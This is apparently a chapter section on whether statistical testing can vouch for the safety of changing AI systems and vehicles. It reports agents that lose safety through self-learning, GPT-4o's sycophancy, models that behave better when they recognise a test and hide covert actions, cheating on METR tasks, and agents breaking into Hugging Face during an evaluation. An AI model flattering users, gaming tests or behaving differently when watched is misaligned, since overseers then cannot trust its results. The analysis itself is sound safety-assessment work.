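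The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses fixed, human-written rules to choose which agent to modify and which agents to keep. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its tools while it is working, so it may change versions during a single task.

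Waymo's good releases are evidence about its next release because the same process approves them all. This is the best argument for carrying evidence forward, but it is weaker if an agent can rewrite the process, because the 51st update may then come from a different process than the 50 good ones before it.

### Agents that learn from experience

An agent can also change without anyone intending it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of AI agents before and after the agents learned from their own work. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote itself notes on what had worked. In another, an optimisation program spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps an agent follows to write code. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software.

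| What changed | Requests refused before | Requests refused after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes to itself | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| The agent's sequence of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The weights of the underlying language models did not change in either experiment, so a tester who identified versions by their weights would have treated each agent as the same system before and after. The change to the sequence of steps also looked harmless. The improved agent wrote three answers and chose the best, and the selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer may also be the most dangerous.

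Models that trained on tasks they had created themselves also became less safe. In one case, Shao and colleagues measured safety after every ten training steps and saw a gradual decline over 200 steps. A tester could in principle follow a trend like this and stop training when safety fell too low.

Memory can cause a more sudden change. The researchers simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Even a very thorough demonstration at round 50 would have described behaviour that changed within the next ten rounds.

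The exact timing is uncertain because ten requests make a very rough test, and ten safe answers in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. In a related experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models chose the action that had earned good ratings in the past, against the interests of the user or the company. Without the memories, they never did so. The cases were designed to tempt the models, so the 60% is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, but the comparison shows that memory alone can cause it.

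Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and reduced successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. Both rates were still far worse than before the agent had any notes.

When every copy of an agent keeps its own memory, the copies also come to behave differently from one another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each completes 100 tasks without a failure. The pooled record of 100,000 tasks supports an average failure rate of at most about 3 in 100,000, but the record of any single copy supports a rate of at most about 3 in 100 for that copy. A copy that has learned a bad habit from one unusual customer will barely affect the average.

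### Robots that forget their limits

Developers might hope to train a system to keep its safety rules while it learns everything else. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learning methods on three simulated robots. Two had to run as fast as they could under a speed limit, while the researchers removed or restored legs every million time steps. The third, a robot arm, had to close a tap, press a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, then repeat all three tasks. The rules about speed and the mug stayed the same throughout.

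Some methods aim only to do the task well, while others add a way to retain old skills, a penalty for breaking the rules, or both. The table gives four results for the robot arm. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, summed over the time steps spent on a task.

| Method | Designed to retain old skills | Designed to obey the rule | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | 89% | 112,000 |
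| PPO with EWC | Yes | No | 88% | 130,000 |
| CPO | No | Yes | 85% | 69,000 |
| Safe EWC | Yes | Yes | 14% | 25,000 |

Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues developed, protected the mug largely because it failed to do the job. CPO did the job but tipped the mug much more often just after a task changed, even on its second encounter with the button. The safety costs of the first three methods varied so much across runs and tasks that their order is uncertain. Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to keep both skills and safety. One partial exception was CPPO-PID, a safety method that broke the speed limit on the running robots far less often than PPO and forgot no more of its earlier skill.

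Because violations rise after a change, a tester who lets a robot settle before starting to count will underestimate its failure rate. As an invented example, suppose a robot normally breaks a rule once in 10,000 steps, but once in 100 steps during the 10,000 steps after each change. With one change per million steps, it breaks the rule about 200 times in a million steps, but the tester will count only about 100. If changes become ten times as frequent, the true figure rises to about 1,090.

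A tester can deal with this by treating the changes as part of the operational profile and including them in the test as often as they will occur in use. The tester must then know how often they will occur, and must assume that the robot handles its twentieth change about as well as its second. Coursey and colleagues also signalled each task change to the learning methods, and they expect gradual changes in the real world to need less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

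Sometimes the rule itself goes out of date. A following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic, so a car that obeys it perfectly can still be dangerous. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, adjusts the rules to the conditions that the system predicts. The method also compares how fast the conditions will change with how fast the system can adapt:

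ρ = speed of adaptation required / speed of adaptation the system can achieve

If ρ is above 1, the system cannot keep up, and the method makes it more cautious. In a simulated motorway merge, this led to fewer safety violations than fixed rules. But the simulator supplied the traffic conditions directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Tomashevskiy therefore limits the claims to cases where the estimates are accurate and a safe action is available.

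### The GPT-4o update

Developers of public chatbots replace the version in use, often for hundreds of millions of people at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

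OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the update's flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI asked human testers to concentrate on tone and style but did not explicitly tell them to look for sycophancy, and some of them thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The reactions were positive, and OpenAI released the update.

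People often like flattery, so a test that relies on their approval can count flattery as a success. The fourth premise did not hold here because nobody had listed flattery as a failure. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without correcting that mistake.

OpenAI's training had a similar weakness. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's early assessment that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. One change rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. In a passage reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI added that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A short test can record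 that someone enjoyed a flattering answer, but not that they may regret a decision based on it a month later.

Wide use also means that a harm too rare to show up in a trial can still affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update gave seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each week, 5,000 people would receive it in the first week. A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

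Returning to the earlier version was a statistically sound remedy because it already had a record of use and its surroundings had hardly changed in three days.

### Models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently in a test and in use while its software stays the same. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may acquire a similar ability in training without anybody intending it.

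In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. They counted only cases in which the model mentioned the test in its written reasoning, so the true share may be higher. They also trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. However, a model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested and more when it believed it was not, so they could not rule out that recognising the test accounts for part of the improvement.

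Suppose that a model never misbehaves once it recognises a test, and that o3 recognised none of the tests before the new training. For recognition alone to cut the rate of misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests after training. Recognising 20.6% would lower the rate only to about 10%. The training therefore probably had a real effect, unless the model often recognises a test without mentioning it.

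The same assumption shows what recognition does to a reliability demonstration. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, and r the rate at which it fails when it does not recognise one. If it never fails in recognised tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × r

If the model also never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is r. Only the unrecognised cases count as evidence, so n clean cases support a 95% bound of about 3 / ((1 − a)n). For the standard test of 2,995 uses, the bound becomes:

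| Share of test cases recognised | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 980 |
| 20.6% | 1 in 790 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |

When a is 20.6%, the effect is small and a tester could make up for it with a quarter more testing, but when a is 99%, the tester would need a hundred times the original amount. In practice nobody knows a, because the model may not mention everything it recognises, so the tester cannot correct for it with any confidence.

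The second premise, that the operational profile is the same in testing and in later use, is the one that fails. Test cases differ from almost all real ones in that the system is being tested. Most software behaves the same either way, so testers can ignore this difference. For a model that responds to it, the test and the real world may differ as much as Ariane 4's trajectory differed from Ariane 5's, even if the requests look alike. Freezing the weights keeps the model's response to each situation the same, so a model that behaves differently in tests will continue to do so.

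### When cheating spoils the score

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives models tasks of various lengths and reports a time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

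Scoring can matter a lot. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at tasks of the same length, solving 40 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 30.

| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| By leaving those attempts out | 40 out of 70, or 57% |
| As success | 70 out of 100, or 70% |

The model falls short of 50% under the first rule and passes it under the other two. The choice of rule can change a time horizon far more than it changes the success rate. Suppose the honest success rate is 50% for ten-hour tasks and falls by ten percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If counting cheating as success adds 30 points at every length, the time horizon rises from ten hours to 80, which is three doublings. METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, or at least four and a half doublings.

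Cheating should count as failure when the claim is about how often a model delivers honest, working software. Judging what the model might be capable of may require the other figures too, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating.

Testers of a learning system can decide in advance what counts as a failure and later find that their rule no longer fits. For example, "the program passes the automatic checks" is a good definition of success until a model learns to pass the checks without doing the work. If the testers then change the rule, they cannot compare the new results with the old ones, and critics may suspect them of choosing the rule that favours them. Publishing the result under every reasonable rule, as METR did, avoids that suspicion, but the resulting range is too wide to support a narrow claim.

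Tests can cause damage as well as produce misleading scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation.

### Forecasts that held up

Tests have also predicted later behaviour well, most easily when the system has stopped learning and its surroundings are stable. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, cite an agent that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it with no further learning. Its opponents varied from race to race, but the physics, the controls and the aim of the game stayed the same.

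Gazi and colleagues contrast this with phone apps that learn when to send people health advice. Developers cannot simply freeze these apps, because people's needs change, medicine and phones change within a few years, and users who receive badly timed messages may delete the app. Developers therefore have to expect repeated rounds of use, analysis and redesign, and a failure rate from one round may not apply to the next.

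Improved ability can also carry over to tasks outside the test. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, while the original agent solved 14.2%. The improvement also held with a different language model. When both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved agent scored 59.5%. Measuring success rates of this size takes far fewer tasks than measuring how often the same agents commit rare harmful acts.

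Developers can make a chatbot's test resemble real use by replaying past conversations. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers do this with ChatGPT. They strip out identifying details, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. A grading program then looks for unwanted behaviour. The rates found this way gave a useful forecast of the rates after release. Models were also less likely to suspect a test than in artificial scenarios, so the method lowers a, the share of test cases that the model recognises.

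Replaying past conversations with a new model works only if users bring it much the same requests as they brought the old one and the grader knows what to look for. A grader not told to look for flattery might have passed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Replaying single answers also cannot show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had written all of it, or how a person's habits would have changed over months. Under the 3/n rule, a million replayed conversations without a given failure still leave open a rate of 3 in a million, or 1,500 failures a week for a service with 500 million weekly conversations.

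Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a particular harmful output. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the researchers can calculate the probability of a specific sentence without waiting for the model to write it. They found that the highest probability of the harmful output across a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows.

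In an invented example, the highest probability of a harmful output is one in a billion among 100 requests, one in 100 million among 1,000, and one in 10 million among 10,000. It rises tenfold each time the number of requests does, so the highest probability among a million requests should be about one in 100,000. Users who repeat that request often enough will eventually get the harmful output. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

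This avoids part of the difficulty that Butler and Finelli described. Testers could learn how reliable a flight computer was only by waiting for it to fail, whereas a language model's internal probabilities show how close it came to producing a harmful output. The forecast still holds only if the pattern continues beyond the tested range, someone has named the harmful output beforehand, the model does not change, and later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. Developers can repeat the measurement after an update, but not for kinds of request that nobody has yet sent, such as those that will arrive once the model can operate a user's bank account.

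## What statistical evidence can still support

Developers and regulators dealing with a changing system can stop it from changing, make a weaker claim about it, monitor it for changes, limit their claims to averages, or put a fixed safeguard around the part that changes.

### Freezing and retesting

The most direct response is to restore the first premise, that people use the system that was tested. Developers do this by releasing only fixed versions and counting exposure separately for each. An agent's memory has to stay fixed too. A company can let an agent take notes during a job and then reset it to the tested state before the next job starts, but the agent then learns nothing from one job to the next.

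A tester with the kind of detailed log that Salako and Muhammad describe can pick out the data for one version in one set of conditions, such as a dry urban junction in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their made-up example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions in such conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. This supports a miss rate of at most about one in 7,900 decisions, at 95% confidence. The figure applies only to that version in those conditions, so covering ten versions in 20 sets of conditions would take 200 such records.

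Frequent retesting also raises the standard each test must meet. The 2,995-use test passes one in 20 versions that fail once in 1,000 uses, so a developer who submitted 50 such versions in a year could expect two or three to pass. To keep the chance of passing any of them below 5%, each version needs a test at 99.9% confidence, which takes 6,905 failure-free uses.

Known faults keep doing harm while a new version is being tested. Suppose that a program handles 10,000 uses a day and fails once in 1,000, and that a new version would halve the failure rate. Each day of delay then allows five extra failures. If testers can also run 10,000 test uses a day, showing that the new version fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about seven hours and allows one or two extra failures. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes 30 days and allows 150. The shorter test is clearly worthwhile,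 but the delay from the longer one may do more harm than the test prevents.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that after a change, assessors usually either reuse all the old evidence or discard it and retest from scratch. Several regulators accept a changed product if it is no worse than the existing one. Transport regulators use the standard "globally at least equivalent", and the US Food and Drug Administration uses "substantial equivalence". Neither rule specifies how much the old record should count once new evidence arrives. Bayesian carry-over is meant to fill that gap.

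Freezing the system does not work when its environment changes, when the model detects that it is being tested, or when the system is useful only because it adapts. For road deaths, it also fails because no fleet drives enough miles on a single version to provide the statistical evidence.

### Claiming less

A regulator deciding about next month does not need a claim about a car's whole life. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this fact to relax the fifth premise, that the exposure is large enough to support the claim. They call the method confidence bootstrapping.

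1. Before the system enters use, the assessor states a probability that it has no dangerous design fault. Inspection, simulation and driving on private tracks can support this figure.
2. The operator runs a few copies for a short time without an accident.
3. The assessor calculates how much more operation the clean record supports, at a chosen confidence that no accident will happen. This amount is the confidence horizon.
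4. The operator runs the system up to the horizon. If nothing goes wrong, the new operation joins the record and the horizon moves further out.

The horizon is k times the past operation, where k depends only on the prior belief and the confidence required.

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
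| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

These figures come from the least favourable prior, as in other conservative Bayesian calculations. Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that there is no fault. The calculation assigns the other 8% to the worst case, a faulty car that will probably survive the trial and then crash soon afterwards. For a horizon of five times the trial, that car has about a 69% chance of a clean trial, followed by an 84% chance of an accident before the horizon. Multiplying 8%, 69% and 84% gives 4.6%. Dividing by the overall 97.5% chance of a clean trial gives 4.8%, just within the 5% allowed.

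Bishop and colleagues apply this to test cars. A decision maker is 80% sure that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident in each stage, so k is 3. One car drives for the first month, three cars can drive for the second, and nine for the third, which brings the record to 13 vehicle-months. That record supports another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, even a car at the assumed limit has about a 1% chance of an accident in its first 100 vehicle-months, so treating the cars as faultless does little harm at this scale.

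Staging limits how many cars are on the road when a bad design causes its first accident, but it does not make the cars safer. Someone who is 80% sure at the start accepts up to a 20% chance that the fleet will have an accident at some point, whatever the schedule. Suppose that each car has an accident every ten months on average. A company that launched 1,000 at once would have about 100 accidents in the first month. The staged programme has a 73% chance of having its first accident within the 13 vehicle-months, when at most nine cars are in use.

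Fast fleet growth shortens the horizon. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator tests five heavy vehicles on a restricted site for two years. With k at 5, the 120 vehicle-months of clean running support 600 more, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year instead, the horizon stays above 15 months. If a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles each month from the beginning, its horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times its age, so with k at 5, a one-year-old fleet has a horizon of about a year and a half.

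The method depends heavily on the first step, and past failures are a reason for caution about it. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 was certain to be lost, even though engineers had spent heavily on developing and checking both.

A single accident removes all the confidence, because the calculation assumed there was no fault to cause one. This is sensible for a new car, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is alarming when the target is one per 100 million kilometres. Later it becomes too strict, because even a car that meets its target will have accidents once the fleet has driven far enough. Bishop and colleagues have not yet extended the method to cover this later period.

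They also require the failure rate to stay the same. They think this is plausible for vehicles in mines and factories, where engineers avoid changing critical functions. For cars sold to the public, it holds only between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade does no harm.

Software that serves many people can move through the stages quickly, which suits frequent updates. With k at 5, each clean stage makes the record six times as long. A chatbot update that starts with 1,000 conversations can reach 7.8 million in five stages, or five days at one stage a day. This rollout would catch a fault that appears at once but miss a harm that takes a month to appear. The first users may also not resemble the rest. Bishop and colleagues similarly note that one test vehicle cannot sample every region where the fleet will later drive.

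### Watching for a rise

Monitoring does not restore the premises about an unchanged system and unchanged surroundings. It can warn the operator that one of them has failed.

The tester has to check the record repeatedly, which ordinary tests do not allow. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate if the tester looks once, but the rate rises to about 19% if the tester looks at ten evenly spaced moments and stops at the first alarm. Sequential tests solve this problem by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gambler who bets against a hypothesis and whose growing capital measures the evidence against it.

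For a fleet of cars, the hypothesis is that the death rate is still the human one, r₀ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The gambler bets that an update has raised it tenfold, to r₁ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁷. Starting with £1, the gambler has, after n miles and d deaths,

W = (r₁ / r₀)^d × e^(−(r₁ − r₀)n)

Each death multiplies the money by ten, and each mile without one reduces it very slightly. If the rate is still r₀, the bets are fair and the average holding stays at £1. In a fair game, someone who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. An alarm set at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs and however often people check it.

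If the rate really has risen to r₁, the logarithm of W grows on average by

r₁ ln(r₁ / r₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

per mile. This is 2.51 × 10⁻⁷ − 0.98 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.53 × 10⁻⁷. The alarm needs ln(20), which is 3.0, so the delay is about 20 million miles, during which about two people die. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that no test with the same limit on false alarms can be faster on average. This particular test is a little slower. One death can bring the gambler no more than £10, so the alarm has to wait for at least a second, and the average works out at about 25 million miles and nearly three deaths.

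At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need to drive for five or six weeks before the data showed that a version was dangerous. If the company released a new version every two weeks, it would have replaced the dangerous one before detecting the problem. The hypothetical 100-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock used would need almost a year.

The same formula, applied to their rates for injuries and crashes, shows where monitoring is practical.

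| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles to notice a tenfold rise | Miles to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 20 million | 711 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 277,000 | 10 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 112,000 | 4.1 million |

With 4 million miles of driving a week, monitoring would detect a tenfold rise in injuries within half a day and a doubling within three weeks. Detecting a doubling of deaths would take more than three years. Monitoring works well for common events and large changes, but it would confirm a rise in rare events such as deaths only long after the rise began.

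The delay in detecting a rise also depends on when the bet started. While the rate is normal the gambler slowly loses money, so after 100 million ordinary miles the £1 has typically shrunk to less than a tenth of a penny. If the rate then rises tenfold, the gambler must first win back those losses, and the delay grows from 20 million miles to about 67 million. Restarting the bet at every update avoids this for changes that updates cause. Changes in traffic or weather have no known start date, so the tester has to restart often to catch them quickly, and every restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

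A better approach is to monitor something that happens constantly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for learned robot controllers. A barrier certificate is a function of the robot's position and movement. If it behaves as it should at every step, the robot will stay in its safe area. The monitor checks the certificate at each step, so evidence accumulates within seconds. Each check takes as little as 0.42 milliseconds, and an alarm stops a robot arm and locks its joints. No normal run set off the alarm. Without the stop, the arm left its permitted space in 83 of 180 runs with an injected or natural fault.

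That speed has drawbacks, because a stopped arm doesn't finish its task and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. The certificate is also specific to one controller, so developers who retrain the controller may have to retrain the certificate too.

Many systems offer no such signal, and a person has to judge each outcome. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a method that combines many judgments made by a program with a few reliable ones and still limits false alarms. This makes monitoring cheaper, but somebody must still decide what counts as harm. For example, a monitor that counted users' complaints would have missed flattery.

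### Guarantees about averages

Some methods do not require the future to resemble the past and hold for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses, so they seem to avoid the first three premises. This is possible because their claims are about a running average rather than the next use.

Yu and colleagues wanted to save money by using a cheap language model for easy questions and a slower, stronger model for hard ones. Their system calls the stronger model when the cheap model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, it still occasionally calls the stronger model, at random, to check the cheap model's answer. It gives each mistake found this way extra weight to account for the unchecked answers. The system then uses a betting-based statistical test of the hypothesis that a threshold is unsafe, and adopts the threshold only when the evidence against that hypothesis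 is strong enough.

They prove that, for any stream of questions, there is at least a 90% chance (or whatever confidence the user picks) that at every moment, the threshold then in use would have kept the average loss over all the questions so far within the tolerance if it had applied from the start. The average gives more weight to questions on which the system bet more.

Suppose a threshold has produced errors on 200 of 10,000 questions, or 2%, and the tolerance is 5%. Then a new kind of question arrives, and the cheap model gets every one wrong. If all questions are weighted equally, the average error rate passes 5% only at the 316th wrong answer in a row, so the theorem does not protect someone who asks the 100th of these questions.

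In an experiment where the questions grew harder over time, a fixed threshold chosen on the earlier, easier ones broke the 5% limit, while the method's adjusting threshold stayed within it. In another test, with a limit of 8%, the method sent only 19% of questions to the stronger model. For practical use, Yu and colleagues recommend a simpler rule that saves more money. Its proof assumes that the questions come from an unchanging source, and for changing data they rely on its good results in their tests.

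The method also needs outcomes that somebody can check. Yu and colleagues measure the loss against the stronger model, so a mistake both models make counts as no loss.

Betting does not avoid the problem of rare failures either. Suppose the checker sees every outcome and stakes as much as the rules allow. With a tolerance of ε, each correct answer then multiplies the checker's money by 1/(1 − ε). Turning £1 into £20 without an error takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) answers, the same number that the failure-free formula gives. At a tolerance of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the test would still take 275 million miles. If the checker sees only one outcome in ten, the test takes about nine times as long under the betting rules that Yu and colleagues use.

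Adaptive conformal inference is a related method for predictions that come with a margin of error. A forecaster might give tomorrow's temperature as a range and want to be wrong one day in ten. After each miss the forecaster widens the ranges, and after each hit narrows them a little. Let a be the error setting, which makes the ranges wider when it is lower. After each day,

new a = a + γ × (0.1 − miss)

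where miss is 1 if the temperature fell outside the range and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the steps. Adding up these changes over T days shows that the share of misses differs from 10% by exactly (first a − last a) / (γT). The setting can never stray far outside the interval from 0 to 1, because at 0 the range includes every temperature and at 1 it includes none. So with γ at 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 days is within about one percentage point of 10%, whatever the weather does.

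The proof assumes nothing about the weather, so the result is general but weak. A forecaster who gave a range of −100°C to 60°C on nine days and an impossible range on the tenth would also miss exactly one day in ten. For a system with a target of one death in 100 million miles, the same step size would require about 10 billion miles before the guarantee became meaningful. The method also learns only by making errors.

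Banerjee and Raju aim for a claim closer to present risk. Their model uses an AI system's interactions to infer hidden levels of risk that come from its data, its hardware and its learned model. It assumes that these levels change slowly while the interactions change fast, which lets it separate a lasting shift from ordinary variation. Each formal guarantee holds only under its own assumptions. Their claim is more useful than that of Yu and colleagues but requires stronger conditions.

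Slow change is a reasonable assumption for a wearing machine or an ageing population, but a doubtful one for the customer-service agent whose safety collapsed within ten rounds after one rewarded refund. A model built on this assumption would probably treat the first bad answers after such a sudden change as noise. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component caused a risk, and that their division into three sources is a working approximation. The system has no direct measurement of the probability of harm, so its estimates need checking against real outcomes, which are scarce for the worst harms.

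### A fixed safeguard around a changing core

Engineers can freeze only the part of a system that prevents accidents. Many self-driving cars have a component that proposes each movement, a checker that approves or rejects it, and a fallback that brings the car to a safe stop. If the checker is simple and contains no learned parts, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and keep it unchanged while the rest of the car changes.

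Zhao and colleagues use the safeguard to defend the RAND assumption of a constant failure rate. The safeguard makes the car's overall failure rate much lower than that of its learned software, and the overall rate might stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. This would restore the first premise for the part that matters most. They call a constant rate only a first approximation because, as with the X-62A, new software gives the safeguard different failures to catch. An earlier statistical study found that the accident rates of self-driving cars looked constant over time, but Zhao and colleagues do not think this finding is enough to justify the assumption.

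In simulated driving tests, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022) found that further training of the driving software sometimes made the safety monitor less effective. In some cases the software became safer when assessed without the monitor, but the car as a whole became more dangerous.

For example, suppose the monitor catches 99.9% of simple mistakes, such as driving at a parked car, but only half of the subtle ones, such as misjudging a cyclist's turn.

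| Per million miles | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mistakes by the driving software | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle mistakes by the driving software | 1 | 2 |
| All mistakes by the driving software | 101 | 12 |
| Share that the monitor catches | 99.4% | 91.6% |
| Mistakes that reach the road | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Training removed nearly nine in ten of the software's mistakes, but they were ones the monitor would have caught anyway, so the monitor's success rate fell even though the monitor itself had not changed. Bishop and colleagues conclude that a monitor's effectiveness can only be measured for the particular vehicle it protects, and that adding a monitor does not make a statistical demonstration any easier.

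A safeguard can also go out of date when the system it protects changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) studied a learned controller with a shield, a program that overrides actions it predicts to be unsafe. When the researchers changed the braking force and mass without updating the shield, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes and heavy loads. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions at every setting they tried.

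This happens because stopping distance grows with mass. With constant braking force F, a car of mass m at speed v stops in a distance of mv² / 2F. A car of 1,500 kilograms at 20 metres per second, with a braking force of 9,000 newtons, stops in 33 metres. With 300 kilograms of passengers and luggage, it needs 40 metres. A shield still set for 33 metres brakes too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour).

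With weak brakes, the repaired shield intervened more often and the controller did its task less well. Retraining the controller recovered some of the lost performance, but mainly when the system could accelerate hard. Still, engineers can update a stopping distance by weighing the car, and they can see what the update does, which is much easier than judging an update to millions of learned weights.

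Bishop and colleagues think that vehicles in mines, factories and on metro lines could have safety monitors simple enough to be probably free of faults, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too fast. They do not make that claim for cars in ordinary traffic. Dangers there can be hard to recognise, braking may not be the right response, and passengers will not accept a car that stops at every possible danger.

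Developers can still check an old safety monitor against each new version of the software. Salako and Muhammad report that Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated drives without a safety monitor, then replayed them with it switched on. Comparing the two shows which crashes the monitor prevents. This is harder on real roads, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted.

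If a new version passes 2,995 such replays, drawn from the crashes it would have had without the monitor, developers can be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most about one in 1,000 of those crashes. The result depends on the simulator and covers only crashes it can produce. Developers can repeat the test for every release, which they cannot do with 275 million miles of driving.

### Regulation that expects change

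A regulator who grants a permit once, based on a single demonstration, assumes that the product will not change. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock wrote that a "one-shot approach" to regulation would not suit a technology that changes so fast, and called for planned adaptive regulation. Under this approach, pilot studies and other work produce new knowledge, scheduled safety boards review it, and the requirements change accordingly. The two also suggested that developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability in the pilots.

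Under such a scheme, a regulator could use confidence bootstrapping to set the number of vehicles allowed by how many the clean record supports, and review that limit when the operator reaches the end of the horizon. Between reviews, the regulator could use sequential tests to check the injury figures every day without raising the risk of a false alarm. The permit would have to define in advance what counts as a new version, since an operator could otherwise keep its clean record after a complete retraining by calling it maintenance.

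If a board meets every three months and the operator updates its software every two weeks, about six releases will go out between meetings. The permit therefore needs some rules that take effect without a meeting, such as an automatic cut in fleet size after an alarm. The board also needs information that does not come from the operator, such as the school districts' camera footage of Waymo's cars.

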